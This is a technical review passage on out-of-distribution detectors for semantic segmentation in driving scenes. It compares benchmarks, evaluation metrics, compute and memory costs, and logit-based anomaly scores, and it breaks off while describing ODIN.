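# Out-of-distribution detectors for dense prediction: how the main families work and what they cost in speed and memory

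## Detecting unknown objects pixel by pixel, and the 2021 table that compares the methods

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. It is a form of dense prediction, in which a neural network outputs a value for each pixel. Another form is depth estimation, which predicts a distance for each pixel. A segmentation network labels every pixel, including those that show something absent from its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to identify those pixels. It gives each pixel an anomaly score, and the higher the score, the less the label should be trusted. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes two uses for these scores. A car's planner can slow down or hand control to a safety driver when a group of pixels scores high, and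 a data team can select high-scoring images for human labelling.

Detectors differ widely in how much time and memory they need. Some compute the score from values the network has already produced. Others run the network fifty times or keep a second network in memory. In *Triggering Failures* (2021), Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues concluded that existing methods were either accurate or fast but not both, and they included a table rating eight types of method on accuracy, speed, memory and training needs. Whether those ratings hold up depends a good deal on what counts as unknown and on how one measures accuracy and resource use.

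### Why an unknown object gets a known label

Most segmentation networks for driving train on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities with 19 classes. For each pixel such a network outputs 19 raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{19}$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j}}$$

The 19 probabilities are positive and add up to one. The pixel gets the label of the most probable class, whose probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Because there is no "none of these" class, the pixel gets one of the 19 labels even if all the logits are equal and each class has a probability of 1/19, about 5%. That case is fairly harmless because the low MSP reveals the problem. But if the logit for road is 6 and the other eighteen are 0, road gets a probability of 0.96. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent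 such a high MSP on an unfamiliar object, since the training loss only measures how well the network distinguishes the 19 known classes.

Angus and colleagues show this in a photograph with two storage crates. The network labels almost the whole of both crates as road, so a planner that relied on the labels alone would treat that area as free road. Here the MSP is low enough on the crates for a simple detector to pick them out clearly. But a detector that relies on the network's confidence fails when the network is confident in a wrong label. In another example from the same paper, two networks mistake an auto-rickshaw for a car, and its anomaly score is about the same as that of the real cars nearby. In a third, a flooded road is labelled as road and gets a low anomaly score. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, in *Fishyscapes*, show a dog that a network labels as road with high confidence.

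### Unknown objects, ordinary mistakes and edges

A segmentation network mislabels every OOD pixel, because none of its classes is correct for that pixel. It also mislabels some in-distribution pixels, such as when it labels a bus as a truck even though "bus" is one of its classes. A detector of errors therefore has a different target from a detector of unknown objects, though their outputs overlap. The observer network that Besnier and colleagues propose learns to estimate the probability that the segmentation network's label is wrong, and they concede that it could be called an error detector. They also describe their metrics as measuring the detection of misclassified and OOD examples together.

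Most anomaly scores rise at the boundaries between classes, such as the line where road meets pavement, because the network's predictions are uncertain there. Angus and colleagues found highlighted class boundaries in all their example outputs. They tried to remove them with erosion and dilation, filters that shrink and grow regions, but performance improved only by something on the order of 0.001. One detector they tested, an extra output branch trained to estimate confidence in the network's predictions, mostly learned to mark boundaries, since prediction errors tend to fall there. Shadows and distant objects also drew high scores. These problems matter little for a classifier that makes one prediction per image, which may explain why every method in their comparison did markedly worse on pixels than it had on whole images.

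Authors also disagree about what "unknown" covers. Besnier and colleagues count any region without associated training labels, including noise and image alterations. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, restrict the term to objects that fit none of the training classes, so a car in a new colour does not qualify. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, use "anomaly" for a rare instance of something known, such as an odd type of vehicle, and "OOD" for classes absent from training. The narrow sense, a pixel that belongs to none of the training classes, is the most useful for comparing detectors, but it leaves borderline cases, such as whether a van or a rickshaw counts as a car. Chan and colleagues addressed this difficulty by adding a second task, in which anything standing on the road counts as an obstacle whether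 or not its class is known.

Angus and colleagues ran networks trained on Cityscapes on a driving dataset from India that has the same classes plus the auto-rickshaw. Buildings and roads there look different enough that scores rose for known classes as well, so the researchers compared only auto-rickshaws with cars and left out the rest of the image.

### AUROC, average precision and FPR95

A detector turns an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into a map of $H$ by $W$ scores. To act on the map one picks a threshold and flags every pixel above it. Flagged OOD pixels are true positives (TP) and flagged in-distribution pixels are false positives (FP). OOD pixels that escape are false negatives (FN), and the in-distribution pixels that the detector rightly leaves alone are true negatives (TN). Three ratios follow:

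$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Recall is also called the true positive rate. Lowering the threshold traces a curve, and the usual metrics summarise it.

AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution pixel, so a detector that guesses gets 0.5. Average precision (AP, also called AUPR or AUPRC) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A detector that guesses gets an AP roughly equal to the share of OOD pixels in the test set, which may be far below 1%. FPR95 is the lowest false positive rate at which the detector still catches 95% of the OOD pixels, so lower is better. These definitions treat OOD pixels as the positives, and AP changes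 if in-distribution pixels are the positives instead.

Unknown objects are usually small, so these metrics behave quite differently. Chan and colleagues count 0.12% of the pixels in one set of road images as obstacle and 15.31% as obstacle-free, and exclude the rest from evaluation. At 2048 by 1024 pixels, that makes about 2,500 obstacle pixels and 321,000 obstacle-free pixels per image. A detector that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels at a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 2,400 pixels correctly and 3,200 wrongly, a precision of 43%. Its AUROC would still be at least 0.94, because recall would be at least 0.95 at every false positive rate from 1% to 100%. Blum and colleagues consider metrics based on the ROC curve unsuitable for such unbalanced data, so they rank methods by AP and also report FPR95 because it is relevant to safety.

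AP values can't be compared across test sets because precision depends on the share of pixels that are anomalous. In another set that Chan and colleagues describe, anomalous objects fill 13.83% of the pixels, and the same detector with the same two error rates would reach a precision of 94%.

The part of the image being scored matters just as much. Driving benchmarks commonly score only the road and ignore sky, buildings and trees. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) tested one detector on the road alone and then on the full frame of the same images. The detector's AP fell from 87.46% to 0.20%, and its FPR95 rose from 1.81% to 70.49%. Obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels, so an AP of 0.20% is barely better than guessing. Some of this decline may come from the labels. De Martino and colleagues describe them as complete, but Blum and colleagues say that the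 original annotations cover only the objects and a coarse outline of the road. If so, the full-frame test counts unlabelled anomalies as normal. Even so, a detector in a car has to process the whole image or rely on another component to find the road.

A method can also score well on AP and badly on FPR95 on the same test set. Shoeb and colleagues report an AP of 83.70% and an FPR95 of 100% for LR, a method that scores whole segments instead of single pixels. This is probably because LR never proposes a segment for some objects. If those objects contain more than 5% of the OOD pixels, only a threshold that flags every pixel reaches 95% recall.

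Pixel metrics give large objects most of the weight, so newer benchmarks add component metrics, where a component is a connected patch of pixels with the same label. Chan and colleagues measure how well the predicted patches cover each true one, using an adjusted intersection over union (overlap area divided by combined area). They also measure how much of each predicted patch lies on a real object. They count hits (TP), misses (FN) and false alarms (FP) at a series of cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75 and average the F1 scores, where F1 is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ and the counts are of components instead of pixels. Unlike AP and AUROC, component metrics need a chosen threshold on the anomaly score. The benchmark picks whichever threshold gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels. Shoeb and colleagues object that a deployed system has no such labels.

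### The test sets

Six benchmarks recur in the literature, and two of them contain more than one set of images. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) made *Lost and Found* by placing obstacles on German streets and filming them with a stereo camera. Blum and colleagues relabelled some of those images for Fishyscapes and added Cityscapes images with foreign objects pasted in. Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan from real photographs and kept the labels private. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) introduced StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, and Besnier and colleagues introduced CamVid-OOD.

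| Test set | Images | What counts as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 2,104 labelled frames, training and test together | 37 kinds of obstacle on the road, such as a pallet or a football |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 hidden test images from Cityscapes | pasted animals, furniture, boats and the like |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 hidden test images | LostAndFound obstacles, with new labels for the background |
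| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadAnomaly21 | 100 photographs from the web | 26 kinds of object, anywhere in the image |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadObstacle21 | 327 photographs, some at night or in snow | 31 kinds of object, on the road only |
| StreetHazards | 1,500 simulated test images | 250 3D models placed in the scene |
| BDD-Anomaly | 810 real test images from the United States | motorcycles, bicycles and trains, withheld from training |
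| CamVid-OOD | 233 driving images | one pasted animal per image, 19 species |

Fishyscapes also has a Web set, which pastes in newly collected pictures from the internet every three months, so that no one can tune a method to its contents.

Pasting objects into images takes little effort and gives variety, but it leaves traces. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the light on a pasted object often comes from the wrong side, and that software for detecting doctored photographs can find such objects without any information about what belongs in a street. They therefore built StreetHazards in a driving simulator, where the renderer lights the foreign object along with everything else. Shoeb and colleagues leave Fishyscapes Static out of their survey because many detectors train on street images with pasted objects, so a test with pasted objects may overstate their performance. The objection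 about traces also applies to CamVid-OOD, where Besnier and colleagues report one of their best results.

The real-world datasets also have problems. LostAndFound labels children and bicycles as obstacles even though Cityscapes contains both, a complaint that *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) still repeats. Chan and colleagues removed the images containing them to create LostAndFound-NoKnown, which has 1,043 test images. The road figures in the worked example above come from that version.

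BDD-Anomaly exists in two versions under the same name. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) lists the original split as 6,280 training, 910 validation and 810 test images. In the altered version, Besnier and colleagues withheld only motorcycles and trains and kept bicycles as a known class, which left 6,688 images for training and 361 for testing. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) marks the altered version with an asterisk, but readers of other papers have to check the image counts to tell which version was used.

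### What a detector costs

The simplest measure of computation is the number of forward passes, where one pass is a run of a network from image to output. The MSP requires only the pass that produces the labels. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons and averages the results of many runs, took 50 passes in Besnier and colleagues' experiments. Their own method takes the equivalent of two.

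Some detectors also need a backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back towards the input. As a rule of thumb, this takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. In the backward pass, it needs one product to find how the result depends on $x$ and another to find how it depends on $W$. A detector that needs only the gradient with respect to the image doesn't need the product for $W$. If the software skips that product, the backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

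The backward pass also uses extra memory. In ordinary inference, the program can discard a layer's output once later layers have used it, but a backward pass needs many of those outputs again. The output of one layer with 64 channels at 2048 by 1024 pixels takes up 537 MB in 32-bit numbers, and a network has dozens of layers, though most work at lower resolution.

FLOPs count a network's additions and multiplications, and can be used to compare networks of different sizes. A 3-by-3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 at that resolution takes about 155 billion of them. The count is convenient because it doesn't depend on hardware, but for the same reason it is a limited guide to how a network will run on a car's hardware.

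Latency, the time from feeding in an image to having its scores, depends on the machine and on how the software uses it. de Martino and colleagues timed one detector at 234.7 milliseconds per frame on an embedded NVIDIA computer and 106.0 on a desktop graphics card. On the embedded machine, most of that time went into a scoring step that ran on the CPU instead of the graphics processor. Counting passes or network FLOPs would not have revealed this delay. Their target was 25 frames a second, which allows 40 milliseconds in total for each frame. Pass counts sometimes predict latency well. They imply that the observer should run 25 times faster than dropout with 50 passes, and Besnier and colleagues measured a factor of 21.

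Peak memory is the most memory in use at any moment, counting the weights, the intermediate results and any statistics the detector has stored. With 19 classes at 2048 by 1024 pixels, a network produces 39.8 million logits, which take up 159 MB at four bytes each. The anomaly map has one number per pixel and needs only 8 MB. Storing every output from 50 passes of dropout sampling would take 8 GB. Keeping a running average instead avoids this, so a method can be slow and still use little memory.

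Stored statistics can take more memory than the outputs. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a pixel's internal features lie from the average for each class. Angus and colleagues used a separate average for every class at every position. With feature maps at an eighth of the image's height and width, a common size, and 512 numbers per position, those averages alone would take about 1.3 GB. They cut the 512 numbers to 32 so the method would fit in memory on one network, and did not run it on their larger one. They also left out an ensemble method because they didn't have enough GPU memory.

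### The eight rows of 2021

The table of Besnier and colleagues marks each type with a tick or a dash in three columns and describes its training needs in a few words. In plain "yes" and "no" it looks like this:

| Type | Their example | Accurate on OOD | Fast | Light on memory | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | maximum class probability | no | yes | yes | no special needs |
| Bayesian learning | Monte Carlo dropout | yes | no | yes | lowers segmentation accuracy |
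| Reconstruction | generative adversarial network (GAN) | yes | yes | yes | unstable |
| Ensemble | deep ensemble | yes | no | no | costly |
| Auxiliary network | ConfidNet | no | yes | yes | unbalanced training set |
| Test-time attack | ODIN | no, for segmentation | no | yes | extra OOD data |
| Prior network | Dirichlet | yes | yes | yes | extra OOD data |
| Observer | ObsNet | yes | yes | yes | no special needs |

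Reconstruction methods redraw the image with a generative model and look for where the copy differs from the original. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and runs them all. ConfidNet is a small second network that predicts how much probability the main network gives to the true class. ODIN shifts the input image slightly along a gradient and softens the probabilities before taking the largest. A Dirichlet prior network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of them. ObsNet, the observer, is a second network built like the main one that takes input from the main network's inner layers and learns from deliberately provoked errors.

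Besnier and colleagues, who work at the car-parts supplier Valeo and at French universities, invented ObsNet, and its row in their table is the only one with three ticks and no special training requirement. This is a reason to check which marks rest on measurements, but not to dismiss the table. Researchers who introduce a new method usually write the comparison that leads up to it, and this team published its code.

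Two rows with three ticks are not based on the paper's own experiments, which include neither a GAN nor a prior network. The only reconstruction method tested is a plain autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and expands it again. Its AUROC was 59.3% on CamVid-OOD, 67.3% on StreetHazards and 53.1% on BDD-Anomaly, not far above guessing. In the text, Besnier and colleagues say that autoencoders underperform on complex urban images and that better generators need a lot of data or elaborate pipelines. The tick for speed is also doubtful, because Shoeb and colleagues call high inference time a key disadvantage of reconstruction.

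The paper gives no cut-off for a tick, but the methods it tested suggest that the limit lies between one and two extra networks for memory, and between two and three passes for speed. ObsNet needs one extra network's worth of memory and two passes in all, and gets both ticks. The deep ensemble had three members, so it needed two extra networks and three passes, and gets neither. Besnier and colleagues also list ObsNet's overhead among its weaknesses and call it "not ideal for real time applications", which seems inconsistent with a tick for memory.

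The accuracy column is also less reliable than it looks, because a yes-or-no mark doesn't show how large the differences are or how much they depend on the test set. Ensembles get a tick and ConfidNet a dash. The ensemble leads on CamVid-OOD, with an AUROC of 87.7% against 85.1%, but the gap shrinks to 82.3% against 81.9% on BDD-Anomaly, and ConfidNet leads on StreetHazards, 90.3% to 88.9%. BDD-Anomaly hardly separates the stronger methods, with the plain softmax score reaching 80.1% and ObsNet, the best, 82.8%.

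Four years later, Shoeb and colleagues group the methods differently. Their first group contains methods built on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes whole regions and then classifies them. The uncertainty estimation group includes softmax scores, dropout and ensembles, each of which had its own row in the 2021 table. The generative group includes reconstruction methods and methods that estimate how probable a pixel's features are. All remaining methods are grouped as "other", including detectors that add an external module to an already trained network, which are the most similar to ObsNet. Prior networks have no group of their own and do not appear in the result tables.

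The survey separately marks methods in these groups that use outlier exposure, which means training on images of things outside the known classes. In the survey's own experiment with one fixed architecture, scoring pixels by the entropy of their softmax probabilities (how evenly the probability spreads over the classes) gave an AP of 36.87% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Training with outlier images to raise that entropy on unknown objects increased the AP to 85.42% but lowered segmentation quality on the known classes by about two percentage points. The 2021 table lists extra OOD data only for ODIN and prior networks, as a burden.

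The survey has no column for time or memory, but discusses them in remarks on particular methods. According to one such remark, several of the Mask2Former detectors use a backbone with around 200 million parameters, which is too heavy for real-time use in a car. As of July 2026, de Martino and colleagues, who regroup the survey's methods into five families, knew of no published study that systematically measured the latency and energy use of such detectors on embedded automotive or railway hardware.

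## Scores read from the network's own output

The detectors that add the least computation and memory use calculate an anomaly score from the logits that a segmentation network already produces. Because they need class logits, they only work on networks that choose between classes, and not, for example, on a depth network that outputs one distance per pixel.

### Five formulas

For one pixel, let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be the logits, $p_1, \dots, p_K$ the softmax probabilities, and $c$ the winning class. Five scores recur in the literature, written here so that a higher value means a more suspicious pixel:

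$$A_{\text{MSP}} = -p_c, \qquad A_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k, \qquad A_{\text{max logit}} = -z_c$$

$$A_{\text{SML}} = -\frac{z_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad A_{\text{energy}} = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP in 2016 as a baseline for classifying whole images. Hendrycks and colleagues later suggested the maximum logit, and Liu and colleagues adapted the energy score from statistical physics in 2020. The energy score's temperature, $T$, is usually 1. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standardized max logit (SML). The SML uses the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the winning logit over all training pixels that the network labels as class $c$.

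The same formulas can be used outside driving. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) applies the softmax, maximum logit and energy scores to the voxels (3D pixels) of lung scans. It averages each score over the voxels labelled as tumour to get one number per scan.

Entropy uses more of the softmax output than the MSP does. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.5, which is then the MSP. If a single other class has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If the remainder is spread evenly over the other 18 Cityscapes classes, the entropy is 2.14. In a master's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Post-hoc Decoupling Semantic Segmentation*, Zöngür (2024) argues that confusion between two classes usually means the pixel lies where two known objects meet, and that confusion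 among many classes is a better sign of something unknown.

### What softmax leaves out

If a three-class network gives one pixel the logits (6, 2, 1) and another the logits (3, −1, −2), both pixels get the same softmax probabilities. The second set of logits is the first with 3 subtracted from each, which multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by $e^{-3}$, and this factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Any score computed from the probabilities alone is therefore the same for both pixels.

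| Quantity | Logits (6, 2, 1) | Logits (3, −1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Entropy | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 3 |
| Log-sum-exp (energy with the sign reversed, $T=1$) | 6.02 | 3.02 |

The maximum logit and the energy score both rate the second pixel as more anomalous. This helps if unknown objects tend to produce low logits for every class, which is the assumption behind both scores.

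The two are also closely related. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} = z_c - \log p_c$$

so the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum logit by $-\log p_c$. That is 0.02 in the example and can't be more than $\log 19 \approx 2.94$ with 19 classes. When the network is confident, the two scores are almost the same.

The MSP and the energy score can change in opposite directions when the network gives several classes similarly high logits. If one class has a logit of 6 and the rest are very low, the MSP is close to 1 and the log-sum-exp used in the energy score is about 6. If a second class also has a logit of 6, the MSP drops to 0.5, which suggests a less familiar input, but the log-sum-exp rises to 6.69, which suggests a more familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out this difference.

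This may explain why the maximum logit often does better than the MSP when classes resemble each other. For example, a network may give a large vehicle high logits for both bus and truck. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) attributes this explanation to Hendrycks and colleagues, who found AUROC gains of more than 10 points in some tests on large image collections, but only a minor difference on a small collection with ten classes.

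### Confident wrong labels

Entropy fails where the MSP does, as on the auto-rickshaw that two networks classified as a car, because a distribution with nearly all its weight on one class has low entropy. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026) describes both scores as needing little computation but being overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

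The maximum logit and energy scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. In Zöngür's example images, the energy score misses several animals on roads. Zöngür suggests that the vehicle classes in Cityscapes get high logits whenever a distinct object stands on the road. In that case the logits are high in absolute terms too, so leaving out the softmax doesn't help.

The table compares the five scores by AP, in percent. DeepLabv3+ and OCRNet are convolutional networks, which build up a representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Road Anomaly is an older set of 60 photographs from the web. The RoadAnomaly21 figures come from that benchmark's public validation images. The SML figures use the plain formula, with no filtering afterwards.

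| Score | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, DeepLabv3+ (Jung and colleagues) | LostAndFound, DeepLabv3+ (Zöngür) | Road Anomaly, DeepLabv3+ (Zöngür) | LostAndFound, OCRNet (Zöngür) | RoadAnomaly21, OCRNet (Zöngür) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6.02 | 23.08 | 20.56 | 26.16 | 33.72 |
| Entropy | 13.91 | 41.99 | 23.08 | 43.96 | 36.90 |
| Maximum logit | 18.77 | 58.95 | 25.88 | 63.37 | 34.52 |
| SML | 27.61 | 33.63 | 13.67 | 50.71 | 19.05 |
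| Energy | not tested | 60.07 | 25.77 | 66.63 | 31.57 |

Energy and the maximum logit stay within about three points of each other, as expected from the formula. They far outperform the MSP on road obstacles, but their advantage is small on the more varied web photographs. In the last column, entropy performs best and energy performs worse than the MSP.

The gains in AP also come with little improvement on the hardest obstacles. On LostAndFound with DeepLabv3+, switching from the MSP to the maximum logit raises AP from 23.08% to 58.95% but lowers FPR95 only from 31.85% to 29.77%. The highest-scoring pixels are more often real obstacles, but detecting 95% of obstacle pixels still means flagging almost 30% of the normal pixels.

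Jung and colleagues measured how such false alarms would affect the segmentation. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels in Fishyscapes Lost & Found, then ran the detector on ordinary Cityscapes images and relabelled every flagged pixel as unknown. The network's mean intersection over union across classes fell from 80.33% to 19.22% with the MSP and to 26.19% with the maximum logit. It fell to 68.65% with their full method, which adds two filters to SML.

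A good score from one pass of one network can match a weaker score from several networks. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, measured an AUROC of 0.8171 for the energy score and 0.8124 for the entropy of an ensemble on miniMUAD, a small driving dataset. The two methods differ in both formula and number of networks, so the result doesn't show how well an ensemble would do with the energy score.

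### Standardizing by class

A maximum logit of 8 can be low for one class and high for another. Jung and colleagues plotted the maximum logits of known and unknown pixels separately for each predicted class and found that the ranges differed widely between classes. Unknown objects labelled as road could have higher maximum logits than real trains. A single threshold for the whole image then flags the trains before the unknown objects.

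Suppose the maximum logit averages 12 for pixels the network labels road and 6 for pixels it labels train, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. An obstacle labelled road with a logit of 8 would then seem less anomalous than an ordinary train pixel with a logit of 6. SML measures how many standard deviations each pixel's logit falls below the average for its predicted class, so the obstacle gets an anomaly score of 2 and the train pixel gets 0. In Jung and colleagues' test on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this step alone raised AP from 18.77% to 27.61% and cut FPR95 from 38.13% to 15.46%.

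In Zöngür's tests, however, SML does worse than the maximum logit on all four datasets with both networks. The disagreement probably comes from the standardizing step, because the two studies report similar results for the simpler scores. On Road Anomaly with DeepLabv3+, Jung and colleagues report an AP of 20.59% for the MSP and 24.44% for the maximum logit, while Zöngür reports 20.56% and 25.88%.

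One possible reason is that the formulas differ. Zöngür describes SML as standardizing the class scores, whereas Jung and colleagues standardize only the largest logit. If he standardized all 19 logits before taking the largest, he tested a different score from theirs.

The test sets may also matter. When evaluation is limited to the road, most normal pixels have the same label, so standardizing has little to correct and can hide obstacles that the network assigns to classes whose maximum logits are usually low. In the example above, an obstacle labelled train with a logit of 6 gets an SML score of 0, the same as an average road pixel, even though the road pixel's raw maximum logit is 12. This would fit the LostAndFound result, but it is a weaker explanation for the drop on RoadAnomaly21, where objects can be anywhere in the image.

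Other recent papers also report weak results for SML. Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models*, say its performance is limited on several benchmarks. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports component F1 scores below 15 on RoadAnomaly21 and below 12 on RoadObstacle21 for both SML and the MSP.

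Zöngür proposes a different correction, which divides each pixel's logits by the length of its feature vector. A segmentation network computes each logit by multiplying the feature vector by the class's weight vector, so a longer feature vector makes the logits larger in magnitude. When he blurred Cityscapes images and weakened their colours, the lengths of the feature vectors shifted, and the maximum logits shifted with them. Dividing by the length made the distributions of maximum logits on the original and altered images nearly indistinguishable. With DeepLabv3+, it also raised the AP of the energy score from 60.07% to 75.53% on LostAndFound and from 25.77% to 42.78% on Road Anomaly.

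His theoretical argument is weaker than these measurements. He proves that adding a constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and concludes that training does not constrain the overall size of the logits. But dividing by the length rescales the logits, which changes the probabilities.

He also says that the length carries no useful information about unknown objects, because short vectors are a poor sign of them. With OCRNet on LostAndFound, scoring shorter vectors as more likely to be unknown gives an AUROC of 15.77%. But reversing the score's sign would give 84.23%, so unknown objects in that test tend to have longer vectors. This strengthens the case for dividing by the length, since long vectors would otherwise inflate the logits of the pixels the detector should flag.

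### Class boundaries

Jung and colleagues show that the maximum logit also gives high anomaly scores at the edges between known classes, which suggests that the largest logit drops there. In principle, the maximum logit and energy should avoid this, since two classes can both have high logits at an edge.

The erosion and dilation filters of Angus and colleagues gained only about 0.001. Jung and colleagues had more success by standardizing the scores first. Their method then defines a boundary band of all pixels within 8 steps of a change in the predicted label, counting horizontal and vertical steps. It replaces scores in the band with the average of neighbouring scores outside it, then narrows the band by 2 and repeats, for four rounds in all. This moves the scores of the surrounding regions inwards towards the edge.

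A second filter then smooths the whole map by taking a weighted average over a 7-by-7 grid of points spaced six pixels apart, which covers a window 37 pixels wide. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, boundary suppression raised the AP of SML from 27.61% to 31.63%, and smoothing raised it to 36.55%. FPR95 fell by only about one point, to 14.53%.

The same filters made the maximum logit worse, lowering its AP by 1.45 points and raising its FPR95 by 2.60. The MSP gained 1.08 points of AP, but its FPR95 rose by 3.24. Jung and colleagues attribute the maximum logit's decline to the classes' different logit ranges, because averaging a road pixel's logit with a neighbouring train pixel's logit mixes two scales. The small gain Angus and colleagues saw fits this pattern, although they used different test data.

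Jung and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing may erase obstacles no bigger than noise, and a distant obstacle may cover only a few pixels.

### Transformer segmenters

Many newer segmentation networks are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from distant parts of the image. There seems to be no published comparison of all five scores on such a network, so it is too early to say which works best.

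The best evidence for energy comes from Zöngür, who tested it on Mask2Former with Swin-L, a large transformer backbone. Energy led or tied in 10 of 12 comparisons with RbA and EAM, two scores designed for Mask2Former. He did not test the other four scores on that network.

Replacing a convolutional ResNet-101 backbone with the transformer Swin-L raised the energy score's average precision (AP) from 26.54% to 95.13% on the validation images of RoadObstacle21. Zöngür attributes the strength of transformers to their normalization layers, which give nearly all feature vectors the same length (about 13.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.01). But Swin-L is also much larger than ResNet-101, which may explain some of the gain. On LostAndFound, the energy score's AP with Swin-L was only 28.02%, less than half its AP with DeepLabv3+, so equal lengths are not enough to ensure good detection.

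In image classification, *Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* found that the maximum logit had the lowest FPR95 on a Swin Transformer, with energy second, while energy came first on MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that probability-based scores were best at catching ordinary misclassifications on both convolutional networks and a transformer, while other families did better on images far from the training data. These results are for whole images, and Angus and colleagues found that method rankings do not reliably carry over to pixels.

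Moving a detector to a new network also means choosing a new threshold. In Brosch and colleagues' experiments, logits ranged from about −550 to 1500 on DeepLabV3+ and from about −30 to 5 on SegFormer, a transformer. They used their own training loss, so ordinary networks may have different ranges. Nayal and colleagues, who combine the maximum logit with clusters of image features, used training data to estimate thresholds of 1.5 for Cityscapes and 1.1 for a more general image collection.

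### What the scores cost

None of the five scores requires extra training, a second pass or another network. MSP, entropy, maximum logit and energy need no stored data. SML needs a mean and a standard deviation for each class, or 38 numbers (152 bytes) for Cityscapes. Computing these statistics takes one run over the training images before deployment.

On an RTX 3090 desktop graphics card at 2048 by 1024 pixels, Jung and colleagues measured 60.54 milliseconds for the segmentation network alone and 61.41 with SML. Boundary suppression and smoothing added another 13.61 milliseconds, although they increased the operation count by only about 0.01%. The total was 75.02 milliseconds, 24% more than the network alone.

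These measurements support the ticks for speed and memory that Besnier and colleagues gave the softmax row of their table in 2021. Their dash for accuracy is fair for the MSP, which they used as their example, but the same logits can give better accuracy. The maximum logit, already published by then, more than doubled the MSP's AP on LostAndFound with both networks, and it needs even less computation because it skips the softmax.

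## Perturbing the input or the network at test time

The scores in the previous section come from a single run of the network. Another group of detectors slightly changes the input or the network and uses how the output responds. Some shift the colours of the image slightly, while others switch off neurons, add noise to the weights or compare several networks. Most of them need extra passes, so the fairest comparison is with the maximum logit, which adds almost no time or memory, and not only with the weaker MSP.

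### ODIN step by step

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN for networks that assign one class to a whole image. It leaves the trained network unchanged. Its score is a softmax probability at a temperature $T$, a number that divides every logit:

$$S_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

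With $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ makes the probabilities more even. ODIN processes each image in five steps:

1. Run the image $x$ through the network and note the winning class $c$.
2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of $\log S_c(x;T)$ with respect to the image, which is the rate at which the score changes with each colour value.
3. Shift every colour value by a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, so that $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \log S_c(x;T))$.
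4. Run the shifted image $\tilde{x}$ through the network.
5. Take the largest softmax probability at temperature $T$ and flag the image if it falls below a threshold.

An adversarial attack takes the same kind of step in the opposite direction, to make a network misclassify an image. ODIN's step makes the network more confident in the class it has already chosen. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$\log S_c(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S_c(x;T) + \varepsilon \sum_j \left| \frac{\partial \log S_c(x;T)}{\partial x_j} \right|$$

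so the score rises for every image, but it rises most where the gradient is large. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have larger gradients than unfamiliar images with the same softmax score, so the step moves the two groups apart. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

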